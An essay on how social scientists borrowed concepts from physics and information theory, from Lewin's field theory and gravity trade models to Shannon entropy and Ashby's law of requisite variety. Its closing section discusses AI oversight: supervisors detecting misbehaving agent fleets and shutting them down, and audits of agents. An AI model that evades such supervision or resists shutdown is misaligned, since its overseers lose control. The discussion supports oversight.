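Lewin's basic concept was the life space, which consists of a person and the environment as it exists for that person at a given time. It includes anything that demonstrably affects the person's behaviour, even unconsciously. Lewin divided it into regions, which are mostly activities or situations, such as sitting an exam. A region's valence is positive if it attracts the person and negative if it repels them. An unmet need creates tension, which gives a positive valence to activities that seem likely to relieve it. A force is the strength and direction of the resulting tendency to move to another region, or to see the situation differently.

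*Field Theory*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, describes Lewin's three kinds of conflict. Someone halfway between two attractive goals does not hesitate for long, because a small step towards one goal strengthens its pull. Someone between two unpleasant options tries to leave the situation, and the conflict lasts only if something stops them from leaving. In the third kind, the same goal attracts and repels, as when a person wants to join a club but fears the expense.

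Lewin added that repulsion usually fades faster with distance than attraction does. Suppose that, d steps from the goal, the attraction is 10 − d and the repulsion is 16 − 3d. The person approaches until the two balance at 3 steps, where each force is 7. If the goal becomes more attractive, so that the attraction is 12 − d, the person moves in to 2 steps, where each force is 10, so strong fear can be a sign of strong desire. If the goal instead becomes more frightening, with a repulsion of 20 − 3d, the person stops 5 steps away, where each force is 5, and feels less torn.

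These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody had a unit for such forces in people. The predictions depend only on the assumption that repulsion weakens faster with distance than attraction does. In 1948 the psychologist Judson Brown tested that assumption by putting rats in a harness and measuring how hard they pulled towards food, or away from a place where they had received a shock. The pull away from the shock did weaken faster with distance than the pull towards food.

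### What Lewin's group measured

Lewin's student Bluma Zeigarnik published the best-known experiment in 1927. She gave people a series of tasks, interrupted half of them, and then asked which tasks they remembered. If an unfulfilled intention leaves a tension behind, people should remember more of the unfinished tasks. The participants remembered about 1.9 unfinished tasks for every finished one. Zeigarnik also reasoned that the request to recall everything acts as a second force, which favours both kinds of task equally, so more pressure from the experimenter should bring the ratio closer to 1. According to *Field Theory*, experiments confirmed this.

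Later experimenters often found a ratio below 1 when participants could take an unfinished task as a personal failure. A field theorist can explain this by adding a force that protects self-esteem, but a theory that adds a force after each unexpected result rules out very little. In 2025 Romain Ghibellini and Beat Meier pooled the available experiments and found no general memory advantage for unfinished tasks. They did find that people tend to resume them, as another of Lewin's students, Maria Ovsiankina, had reported in 1928.

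Lewin's group also studied when one activity can replace another. A child interrupted while building a clay house for Nicky will still want to return to it after building the same house for Tony, unless the child cared about building a house and not whom it was for. In experiments on changing habits during the Second World War, Lewin compared ways to persuade American housewives to serve unfamiliar meats such as kidneys and hearts. After a lecture, 3 percent of the women served one they had never served before. After a group discussion and a joint decision by show of hands, 32 percent did.

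The researchers in all these experiments counted behaviour, such as tasks recalled or meals served. They varied the supposed causes independently, by interrupting people or letting them decide, so the explanations were not circular. But they could not measure the tension or force itself, and could predict only which group would score higher. The meat experiment also changed several things at once, including the discussion and the public vote, so it could not show which mattered.

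The group's theory of ambition came closer to a usable equation. It holds that people choose the level of difficulty with the highest value of

(valence of success × chance of success) − (valence of failure × chance of failure),

where failure's valence is entered as a positive amount of unpleasantness. John Atkinson later made the theory more specific by assuming that success is worth more on harder tasks and failure hurts more on easier ones. If p is the person's estimated chance of success, Atkinson's formula reduces to (Mₛ − M_f) × p(1 − p), where Mₛ is the person's motive to succeed and M_f the motive to avoid failure. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. People with the stronger motive to succeed should therefore prefer tasks of middling difficulty, and people who mainly fear failure should avoid exactly those tasks. Researchers could test this with questionnaires and games,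 and the formula doesn't need a psychological field.

### London's objection and Lewin's defence

Lewin drew life spaces as maps and analysed them with topology, the mathematics of properties that survive stretching and bending. In 1944 Ivan London argued in the *Psychological Review* that neither the physics nor the topology contributed to the theory's deductions. Lewin's own example of a prisoner illustrates the problem. In topology, a closed curve that does not cross itself divides a plane into an inside and an outside, and any path between them must cross the curve. A psychologist can draw the prison wall as such a curve and deduce that the prisoner has to cross it to get out. But the psychologist drew the wall there because the prisoner cannot leave, so the theorem adds nothing to what the psychologist already knew.

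Topology also lacks distances and directions, but a force needs both a direction and a strength. Lewin therefore invented a "hodological space", where the direction of a step depends on what it leads to. Someone who walks around a fence to fetch a ball is moving towards it psychologically, even while walking away from it. The idea is sensible, but *Field Theory* concedes that nobody developed the mathematics adequately. Lewin also had no general rule for adding forces that point in different directions.

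Lewin defended field theory by saying that it does not claim physical processes explain the mind. In *Field Theory in Social Science*, a collection of his papers published in 1951, four years after his death, he calls it "a method of analyzing causal relations and of building scientific constructs". The editor, Dorwin Cartwright, adds in the foreword that Lewin feared enthusiasm for formal systems might replace description with mere words. Skowron and Wójtowicz (2020) also defend Lewin's approach in *Throwing spatial light*, arguing that topology can clarify psychological concepts even though it does not explain behaviour as mathematics explains events in physics. For instance, Lewin defined a Gestalt, or organised whole, as a system in which changing one part changes all the others. He also observed that a prison wall is more solid for the prisoner's body than for the prisoner's thoughts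 or friendships.

These clarifications are real, so it is unfair to dismiss the whole theory as prestige borrowed from physics. But they don't answer London's objection, because a definition can be useful even if no one can deduce anything new from it.

The vocabulary inspired a great deal of research. Lewin's students and colleagues went on to study group cohesion, conformity and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Managers still follow his advice to look for the forces that resist a change before pushing harder for it. As in a tug-of-war, one side can win by pulling harder or because the other side lets up, but pulling harder makes the rope tighter. Cartwright reports that Lewin expected the mathematical parts of his work to outlast many of the more empirical ones, but the empirical parts lasted longer.

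### From demographic gravitation to trade

Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/d², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, d is the distance between them and G is a constant. Stewart had noticed that universities drew fewer students from places farther away. In the 1940s he replaced the masses with populations and defined a "demographic force", N₁N₂/d², and a "demographic energy", N₁N₂/d. In 1946 the Harvard linguist George Kingsley Zipf reported that traffic between American cities, including bus passengers and telephone calls, was roughly proportional to P₁P₂/D, the product of the populations divided by the distance, which matches Stewart's formula for demographic energy.

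The physical interpretation of the gravity model had little support, since two cities that exchange telephone calls do not accelerate towards each other. Newton's exponent of 2 also has a geometrical explanation: gravity spreads out evenly in all directions, and the area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius. This explanation does not apply to passengers and calls, which travel along routes to chosen destinations. But researchers could easily measure populations, distances and calls, data that Henry Carey had lacked for his law of social attraction, so they could check the formula and change it where it failed.

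In 1962 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen fitted a more flexible equation to international trade. In a common version,

X = A × Y₁ᵃ × Y₂ᵇ / Dᶿ,

where X is the value of one country's exports to another, Y₁ and Y₂ are the two countries' gross domestic products (GDP), D is the distance between them and A is a constant. The exponents a, b and θ are elasticities, which means that 1 percent more distance goes with roughly θ percent less trade. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a sum:

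ln X = ln A + a ln Y₁ + b ln Y₂ − θ ln D.

Researchers collect these figures for many pairs of countries and choose the constants that minimize the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted values of ln X. They often add terms for a common language, a shared border or a trade agreement. Because zero has no logarithm, they have to leave out pairs that do not trade or use another method.

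Economists estimate the distance exponent, θ, from trade data rather than taking it from Newton's law. With θ = 0.9, doubling the distance multiplies trade by 2⁻⁰·⁹, or about 0.54, a 46 percent cut. Newton's exponent of 2 would cut it by 75 percent.

### How much distance reduces trade

Disdier and Head (2008), in *The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade*, collected 1,467 estimates of θ, the exponent on distance, from 103 papers based on trade between 1870 and 2001. The mean was 0.91, and 90 percent of the estimates lay between 0.28 and 1.55, below Newton's value of 2. Trade fell with distance in all but one of the estimates, a much more dependable regularity than most borrowed equations have produced.

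Unlike a constant of nature, however, the distance effect varies from study to study. Disdier and Head calculated that 98 percent of this variation came from differences in the places and periods covered or the methods used, and the rest from chance sampling errors. For example, the effect was larger in samples without any rich countries, possibly because poorer countries have worse transport. The study characteristics that Disdier and Head recorded explained less than half of the variation.

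They also found that the effect rose around the middle of the twentieth century and stayed high, although transport and communication had become cheaper. It was about 37 percent larger in data from after 1990 than in data from before 1970. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Persistence of the Distance Effect in Trade*, Dhanani (2026) added 94 newer papers to their collection, bringing it to 2,700 estimates from 197 studies, and also found no decline. Recent estimates cluster between 0.6 and 1.0. The newer papers are a fair out-of-sample test of the claim that distance still matters, though not of any particular explanation for it.

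Freight costs are too small to fully explain why trade falls with distance. About 80 percent of American shipments by value come from industries where transport costs less than 4 percent of the goods' value. Some economists suspect that people also trade less with distant places because they know less about them and share fewer tastes with them. One study found a distance effect of 1.1 for digital goods consumed over the internet, which have no freight costs.

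### Replacing the physics

Researchers needed to explain why the formula fit past trade before they could use it to predict what would happen if a government built a road or removed a tariff. In the late 1960s and 1970s, they found two explanations that do not depend on gravity.

In 1967 the British geographer Alan Wilson derived a model of travel by counting arrangements. Wilson had noticed an absurdity in the old formula. If the number of workers in a suburb and the number of jobs in a town both double, the formula predicts four times as many trips between them, even though there are only twice as many workers to make them. Wilson fixed the number of trips that leave each place, the number that arrive at each place and the total cost of travel, then looked for the pattern of trips that the largest number of individual arrangements would produce. For large numbers, this is the pattern with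 the greatest Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is

T = K₁K₂ × O × D × e^(−βc),

where T is the number of trips between two places, O is the number leaving the first, D is now the number arriving at the second, and c is the cost of the trip. The factors K₁ and K₂ make the totals come out right, and β describes how strongly cost deters travel.

Suppose two suburbs have 100 workers each, and two towns have 100 jobs each. Every worker lives 2 km from one town and 6 km from the other. If the average trip is 3 km, 75 workers from each suburb must go to the near town and 25 to the far one. The ratio of far to near trips is then 1/3, which makes β about 0.27 per kilometre. If a new bridge shortens the longer trip to 4 km and β stays the same, Wilson's equation predicts that 63 workers from each suburb will go to the near town and 37 to the far one.

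The totals in Wilson's derivation are fixed because each worker makes one trip and fills one job. The prediction also depends on assuming that β stays the same after the bridge opens, which does not follow from the counting. The derivation also explains why different researchers found different curves. If people respond to the logarithm of distance, perhaps because an extra kilometre matters less on a long trip, e^(−βc) becomes a power of distance, with an exponent set by β.

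The economic derivation began with James Anderson in 1979. In Anderson's model, buyers everywhere want goods from every region but buy less of those that trade costs make expensive. Anderson and van Wincoop (2003), in *Gravity with Gravitas*, turned the model into an equation that researchers could estimate:

x = (y₁y₂/y_W) × (t/(P₁P₂))^(1−σ).

Here x is trade between two regions, y₁ and y₂ are their incomes, and y_W is world income. Trade costs multiply the price of goods by t, so t = 1.2 means that goods cost 20 percent more on arrival. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between goods from different regions. P₁ and P₂ are the two regions' multilateral resistance terms, each an average of the barriers between a region and all its trading partners.

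This equation explains why the distance exponent need not be 2. If t grows as the power ρ of distance, the exponent is ρ(σ − 1). For example, with σ = 5 and ρ = 0.225, doubling the distance makes goods about 17 percent more expensive, and trade falls by 46 percent if nothing else changes. Both ρ and σ can vary between industries and periods.

Multilateral resistance matters because two regions trade more with each other when it is harder for them to trade with everyone else. Anderson and van Wincoop illustrate this with two countries, one made up of two regions and the other of a hundred, with all regions equal in size. At first every region sells one unit to each of the 102 regions, including itself. A border barrier then cuts trade between the countries by 20 percent. Each region in the small country now has 20 unsold units. It sells 10 more to itself and 10 more to the other region in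 its country, so trade between the two rises elevenfold. Each region in the large country has only 0.4 unsold units to spread over the hundred regions of its own country, so its trade with each rises by 0.4 percent.

In 1995 John McCallum reported that Canadian provinces traded 22 times as much with one another as with American states, after allowing for size and distance. The result became a famous puzzle. Anderson and van Wincoop applied the same method to 1993 data and got a ratio of 16.4 for Canada, the smaller economy, but only 1.5 when they compared trade between American states with trade across the border. Their own equation gave 10.7 for Canada, mostly because the border had increased trade between provinces about sixfold. They estimated that the border had reduced trade between provinces and states by 44 percent.

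That number is much more plausible than what a ratio of 22 suggests, but it is calculated from the model, not observed. The model assumes, for instance, that each region makes a single good and that barriers are equally high in both directions. It also implies that if every trade cost, including the cost of shipping within a region, fell by the same percentage, the pattern of trade would not change. Cheaper transport would then not weaken the distance effect, which might partly explain why the effect has persisted.

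### Rival models of commuting and migration

The gravity equation has rivals where people move instead of goods. In 1940 the American sociologist Samuel Stouffer proposed that distance matters only because of the opportunities that people pass on the way. In 2012 the physicist Filippo Simini and colleagues developed a similar idea into a radiation model, named after the emission and absorption of particles. It assumes that people take the nearest job that is better than any at home. If m is the population of the home town, n that of the destination, and s the number of other people living within the same distance of home, the share of commuters who go there is

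mn / ((m + s)(m + n + s)).

For two towns of 10,000 people with nobody else nearby, the share is 50 percent. If 80,000 other people live within the distance between them, it falls to 1.1 percent, though the towns are no farther apart. The formula has no exponent to fit, so it is easier to prove wrong than the gravity model. In 2016 Maxime Lenormand and colleagues compared the two approaches on commuting data from several countries. Gravity models generally did better but predicted long-distance commuting poorly.

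In 2025 Oriol Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues used a computer to search for formulas that predict travel between places, without requiring them to resemble the gravity equation. The search produced short, gravity-like formulas that predicted as accurately as machine-learning models with thousands of parameters, and more accurately outside the range of the data used to find them. This is strong evidence for the general form of the equation, in which flows grow with population and shrink with distance.

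Ernst Ravenstein described regularities of this kind in migration in 1885, and gravity equations still account well for which pairs of countries have large migration flows between them. But in 2022 Robert Beyer and colleagues found that the equations fail to explain how those flows change from year to year. The populations and incomes in the equations change slowly and the distances stay fixed, whereas a war can multiply the number of people leaving a country within months.

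## 1943–1975: Entropy, information and regulation in cybernetics

The entropy in Wilson's commuting model came from communication engineering. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, defined it in a 1948 paper on how much information a telephone or telegraph line can carry. That year the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which proposed a single science of control and communication for animals and machines. Sociologists, management consultants and, more recently, writers on AI have borrowed terms from both works.

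### Feedback and Shannon's measure

A system uses feedback when it measures the result of its own action and adjusts the next action to suit. A thermostat does this, and so does a person steering a boat. Correcting too strongly can make the errors grow. Suppose a gun points 10 degrees too far to the right. If each correction moves it back by 1.5 times the error, the successive errors are 10, −5 and 2.5 degrees, and they shrink toward zero. If each correction is 2.5 times the error, they are 10, −15 and 22.5 degrees, and they keep growing.

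While working on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any injury makes people overshoot as a gun can. Rosenblueth knew that damage to the cerebellum causes a tremor when the patient reaches for something. In 1943 the three published a paper that described purposeful behaviour as behaviour steered by feedback. The analogy had a sound basis, because researchers can measure the error of a hand as easily as that of a gun. Wiener expected much less from applying the mathematics to society, where conditions rarely stay the same long enough to yield good statistics.

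Shannon's entropy measures how uncertain somebody is about an outcome before learning it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the outcomes, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has

H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

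A code that uses short symbols for common runs of heads could record 1,000 tosses of the second coin in about 470 binary digits. Shannon proved that no code can use fewer digits on average without losing some of the results. He also proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only this formula meets three reasonable requirements for a measure of uncertainty, but he thought results like the one about codes were the real justification for the definition.

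Shannon entropy has a true zero, when the outcome is certain, and two independent tosses of a coin have exactly twice the entropy of one. Entropy is therefore measured on a ratio scale, which nobody has shown to be true of Fechner's sensations. Shannon also used several independent methods to estimate that ordinary English is about half redundant. In one of them, one person deleted letters from a text and asked another to restore them.

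### The naming of Shannon entropy

According to a popular story, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested the name "entropy" to Shannon partly as a joke. *Energy and Information* (Tribus and McIrvine, 1971) recounts a conversation Tribus had with Shannon in 1961. Shannon reportedly said he had considered calling the function "information" and then "uncertainty" before von Neumann recommended "entropy". Von Neumann told him that physicists already used the function under that name, and that because "no one knows what entropy really is", Shannon would always have the advantage in a debate.

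The joke rests on Tribus's recollection of what Shannon said, and Shannon later contradicted it. When the engineer Robert Price asked about the story in an interview, which Guizzo's *The Essential Message* (2003) dates to 1982, Shannon was "quite sure" that it had not happened. Price (1984) published the taped conversation and noted that Shannon had already used the word "entropy" in a 1945 report on cryptography, at a time when Price believed Shannon and von Neumann were not in contact. The two could still have discussed the name earlier, because Shannon first obtained results with the formula in 1940–41 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann was a professor. Weaver (1949) credits von Neumann with pointing out that Boltzmann had connected statistical mechanics with information. This makes a conversation about entropy plausible but is not evidence that von Neumann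 suggested the name.

### Where information and heat meet

Physicists already had the formula. If p is the probability of each microscopic arrangement of a body, its thermodynamic entropy in equilibrium is S = −k Σ p ln p, which becomes Boltzmann's k ln W when all W arrangements are equally likely. The first formula is Shannon's multiplied by k ln 2, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin for each bit. Tribus and McIrvine use the example of mixing half a mole each of two isotopes. Mixing them raises the thermodynamic entropy by about 6 joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 6 × 10²³ bits, or one yes-or-no decision per atom to separate the isotopes again.

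Tribus and McIrvine conclude that the two entropies are the same function. This is true for the microscopic arrangements of a body, but Shannon's formula also applies to letters, votes and playing cards. *Information and Entropy in Physical Systems* more carefully treats thermodynamic entropy as a special case of Shannon's, for a system in equilibrium with a heat bath. Shuffling a pack of cards creates about 226 bits of uncertainty about their order, but thermal measurements can't reveal that order. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't apply to Shannon entropy in such cases either. For example, replacing every letter in a novel with A lowers the entropy of the text without violating any law of physics.

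The physicist Edwin Jaynes turned the shared formula into a method of inference. Suppose someone knows only that a die's rolls average 4.5, rather than the 3.5 expected of a fair die. Among all the sets of probabilities with that average, Jaynes's rule selects the one with the greatest entropy, because any other would assume something the person doesn't know. Each number is then about 1.45 times as likely as the next lower one, from 5 percent for a one to 35 percent for a six. If the known average is the energy of a gas, the same calculation gives the probabilities physicists use to predict the gas's pressure. If the known average is the cost of a trip, the calculation gives Wilson's commuting formula.

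Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, argued that maximum-entropy inference justifies the rules of statistical mechanics "independently of experimental verification", since they give the best estimates that the available information allows. The method can therefore be used in any field, but it cannot show that its predictions are correct. If a die known only to average 4.5 turns out to show mostly threes and sixes, the estimate was still the best one from that average, and the die has some peculiarity that the estimator didn't know about. Physicists trust the method for gases because they can measure the energy, know that it is conserved and have checked the results.

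Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a link in 1961 that does involve heat. Suppose a memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and somebody resets it to 1 whatever it held before. The memory's entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least as much, so at temperature T they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J.

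*Information Is Not Physical* (2026) stresses that this is the energy needed to erase a bit, and that a bit can stay in memory without using any. The distinction changed physicists' account of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to defeat the second law. In 1971 Tribus and McIrvine still accepted Léon Brillouin's answer that the demon must use energy to produce the light it needs to see the molecules. Charles Bennett later showed that measurement can in principle be done without dissipating energy, but that the demon must dissipate energy when it clears its memory.

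The experiment took half a century to become possible. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) used a laser to hold a tiny silica bead in water at one of two positions, which represented 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the positions, pushed the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. As they slowed the process, the average heat released levelled off at Landauer's limit, kT ln 2. Single runs sometimes released less, since the limit applies only to the average.

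Even at best, the bead ended up on the wrong side in about 5 percent of those runs. In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) achieved complete erasure and measured 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work, where Landauer's formula predicts 0.69. They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side, so nothing was erased. The predicted work was zero, and they measured 0.05 ± 0.03 kT.

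The same laboratory then tested Shannon's formula by erasing less than a full bit. When a particle starts on the left with probability 1/3, the memory holds 0.92 bits, and erasing it should take 0.64 kT of work. Gavrilov, Chétrite and Bechhoefer (2017), in *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form*, measured 0.58 ± 0.07 kT. Over the full range of probabilities, their results followed Shannon's curve for a biased coin with no adjustable constants. The figure of kT ln 2 assumes that the two states are equally large. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews an experiment with an asymmetric memory, in which erasure took less work.

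In practice, people use far more energy per bit than the limit. Tribus and McIrvine estimated that typing a page on an electric typewriter took 30,000 joules for 21,000 bits, or 1.4 joules per bit. The limit is also the same for a bit of a peace treaty and a bit of radio noise, so it doesn't measure how much a message matters.

### Shannon's warning

In December 1953 *Fortune* magazine introduced information theory to its readers in an article that mentioned it alongside relativity and quantum theory. According to *TMI*, a biographical account of Shannon's years of fame, he praised a draft but asked for a more modest opening because his theory was "not in the same league". The magazine kept its original opening. Researchers soon applied the theory to birdsong, and in 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' group on information theory, asked its members whether they should extend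 their interests to management, biology and psychology.

Shannon answered in 1956 with a one-page editorial called "The Bandwagon". He warned that information theory's popularity could collapse overnight when people realized that "a few exciting words like information, entropy, redundancy" do not solve every problem. He expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields and found some early results promising. But he wrote that applying them requires the "slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification" rather than just translating words.

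Some psychologists used Shannon's measure of information in experiments. In 1952 William Hick found that people's reaction time rises by about the same amount each time the number of equally likely signals roughly doubles, so reaction time increases roughly linearly with the number of bits. Other psychologists borrowed only Shannon's terms. His colleague John Pierce complained in a 1961 book, quoted in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016), that much of this literature added new terms to vague old ideas in the hope of "a sort of sympathetic magic". Psychologists still use the word "bit", but few now use the rest of Shannon's theory.

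### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated the most widely cited law of cybernetics, the law of requisite variety. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) uses "variety" for the number of distinguishable states of something, or the logarithm of that number. The law limits how far a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes that disturbances would otherwise cause. Ashby presented it as a game, which *Ashby Ch 11*, a modern rewrite of the book's eleventh chapter, reproduces with a small table. One player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and the table gives the outcome.

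In the larger table below there are 12 disturbances, three responses (A, B and C) and 12 possible outcomes (a to l).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **a** | c | b | **d** | f | e | **g** | i | h | **j** | l | k |
| B | b | **a** | c | e | **d** | f | h | **g** | i | k | **j** | l |
| C | c | b | **a** | f | e | **d** | i | h | **g** | l | k | **j** |

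The regulator's task is to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. No letter appears twice in the same row, so response A can produce outcome a for only one disturbance, and the same is true of B and C. With three responses, the regulator can steer at most three disturbances to any one outcome. There are 12 disturbances, so there must be at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. The choices in bold reach that minimum with a, d, g and j. In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction: log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits.

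The proof requires that no outcome repeats within a row, which means that the same response to different disturbances always has different effects. If one response could give the same outcome for up to four disturbances, the minimum would fall to 12/(3 × 4) = 1. In the same way, thick walls keep a house at much the same temperature in many kinds of weather without responding at all. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, but usually finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

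Given its condition, the law is a theorem about counting, so no experiment could refute it. Ashby later noticed that the law resembles one of Shannon's theorems, and *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) explains the connection. In Shannon's theorem, the capacity of a second channel, used to send corrections, limits how much noise can be removed from a signal. Similarly, a regulator cannot remove more uncertainty than it can pass on through its responses.

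To apply the law to a firm or a state, somebody has to define and count the disturbances, responses and outcomes, then check the condition. Suppose a shop has three ways to respond to complaints. It can offer a refund, a replacement or an apology. If the manager sorts complaints into late, broken and wrong, the shop has as many responses as disturbances. If the manager counts every customer's story as different, it has thousands of disturbances, although nothing in the shop has changed. The shop also doesn't need to reduce the outcomes to one if the owner is content with any of several. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applications of the law to institutions and nations "more art than science". That is fair to most of them, though a manager who did the counting could use the theorem.

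### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulators minimize the Shannon entropy of the outcomes. If one of them sometimes gives two different responses to the same state, both must lead to the same outcome, because otherwise it could lower the entropy by always giving the response that leads to the more common outcome. The regulator can therefore drop one of the two responses without raising the entropy, so in the simplest of the best regulators the state alone determines the response. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) gives the result in this form, in which the regulator is a "homomorphic image" of the system.

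That is all "model" means in the theorem. In the first three columns of the table above, the best regulator answers 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C, so its responses correspond one-to-one with the disturbances. But if one response works equally well in every state, the simplest regulator always gives it, and its "model" contains no information about the system. Low entropy also need not be desirable, since a heater that keeps a bedroom at exactly 45 °C reduces the entropy of the temperature to zero.

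The paper's title also overstates what Conant and Ashby proved. If two actions have the same effect, a regulator that chooses between them at random is as good as any other, but its responses don't mirror the system. Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as "unnecessarily complex". In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that the theorem covers only some good regulators, a point they credit to earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". One premise is that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly.

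Virgo, Biehl and colleagues repaired the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. They prove that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, even if its senses are imperfect, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. However, the beliefs may be trivial, and the model is part of the observer's interpretation rather than something the observer would find inside the agent. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) develops a different version, in which the world and the regulator are both computer programs that exchange data.

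In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a narrower but more practical result in control engineering. They showed that, for a broad class of machines, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates a disturbance if it is to cancel that disturbance completely and keep doing so when the machine's own properties drift slightly. For example, a controller that removes a steady 50-hertz vibration in this way must be able to produce a 50-hertz oscillation itself, and an engineer can look for that oscillator in the controller's design.

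Supporters of the free energy principle, a theory of mind built on a statistical quantity called variational free energy, have drawn on Conant and Ashby's idea, and others have used it to argue that machines can be conscious. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the consciousness argument because the theorem concerns what regulation requires, and a thermostat satisfies it too. This objection is correct, and the paper concedes more than it needs to by accepting that every regulator needs an internal model.

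### Entropy and variety in sociology and management

In the 1960s the American sociologist Talcott Parsons arranged culture, social institutions, personality and the body in a "cybernetic hierarchy". He argued that levels rich in information control levels rich in energy, as a thermostat controls a furnace. An engineer can measure the furnace's output in watts and the thermostat's signals in bits, but Parsons gave no unit for the information in a culture or the energy in a personality. He was therefore using the terms metaphorically, and it is hard to think of an observation that would have contradicted his claim.

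Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, built a theory of organizations on requisite variety. Managers cannot respond separately to everything that happens in a factory, so Beer advised them to reduce the variety that reaches them, for instance with summaries, and to increase the variety of their responses by letting people at lower levels handle their own problems. From 1971 Beer helped Chile's government build Project Cybersyn, which connected state-run factories to Santiago by telex. Its software compared factory figures with forecasts and reported only unusual changes. During a truck owners' strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to direct the trucks that were still running.

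Cybersyn's figures were real measurements, such as the ratio of a plant's actual output to what it could produce with its existing resources, but they were not counts of states. The telex network would have been just as useful to officials during the strike if they had not known Ashby's work. The military coup of 1973 ended the project before anyone could compare it with a simpler system.

The American sociologist Kenneth Bailey calculated entropies. In *Social Entropy Theory* (1990), Bailey proposed replacing sociologists' vague concept of "equilibrium" with Shannon's formula, applied to how people are distributed over categories such as occupations or places. If a town's residents are spread evenly over four income bands, the entropy is 2 bits. If 70 percent are in one band and 10 percent are in each of the others, it is about 1.36 bits. This is a sound statistic, but its value depends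 on the choice of categories. Splitting every band into two equally full halves adds 1 bit, even though nobody's income has changed.

The Dutch economist Henri Theil had avoided the problem of categories in 1967 by starting from individual incomes. His index of inequality, which needs no analogy with heat, is the greatest possible entropy of the income shares minus their actual entropy. Two people who split an income equally score zero, and two who split it 75 to 25 score 0.19 bits. Economists still use the index because, unlike many other measures, it divides exactly into inequality within regions and inequality between them.

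### Requisite variety in papers on AI

Ashby's law has become popular again because AI agents act faster, and in more ways, than the people who supervise them. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies the law to these agents and writes it as V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R), where V(E) is the variety of the environment, V(R) is the variety of the regulator, and V(E′) is the variety that remains after regulation, all measured as logarithms. This is the same subtraction as in the example above, and it depends on the same condition. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025) combines the law with Beer's model and proposes systems in which each level handles its own share of the variety and passes on what it cannot handle.

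*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) illustrates the law with a heater that is too weak to warm a room in a blizzard. But the heater lacks power more than variety. A weak heater with a hundred settings has more variety than a strong one with two, yet it still can't warm the room. The paper also makes a useful distinction between what a system could do and what it will do, and argues that only the second counts towards control.

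Several writers use the law to criticize audits. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a single audit is the wrong kind of oversight for a fleet of agents that choose their own paths, because the audit happens once while the fleet keeps producing new behaviour. The paper calls this a qualitative application of the law and "not an information-theoretic proof". *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, repeats the argument without that caveat.

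The proof's condition can easily fail here. Suppose a fleet can misbehave in 12 ways and its supervisor can approve, restrict or shut it down. Shutting it down has the same outcome in all 12 cases, a stopped fleet, so one response is enough to end any of them. The supervisor still has to notice the misconduct in time, and stopping the fleet may be expensive. These problems of detection, delay and cost are good reasons not to rely on a yearly audit, but they don't depend on Ashby's law. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* explains that a regulator can enforce a legal condition only if the records it receives show whether somebody has broken it.

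At least one recent paper attaches numbers to Ashby's law, though it is about AI systems that grade other systems' answers, not governance. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) treats the grader as a regulator and its reports as a channel. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and the scores the grader gave carried 1.56. The paper also varied how many of an instruction's requirements the grader could see. The feedback loop's effect was −0.120 with none visible, +0.042 with 63 percent visible and +0.048 with all visible. When the experiment compared scores with richer kinds of report, the kinds ranked by accuracy, not by the number of bits they carried. This is consistent with Ashby's law, which limits what a channel can contribute but does not imply that a channel with more capacity will contribute more.

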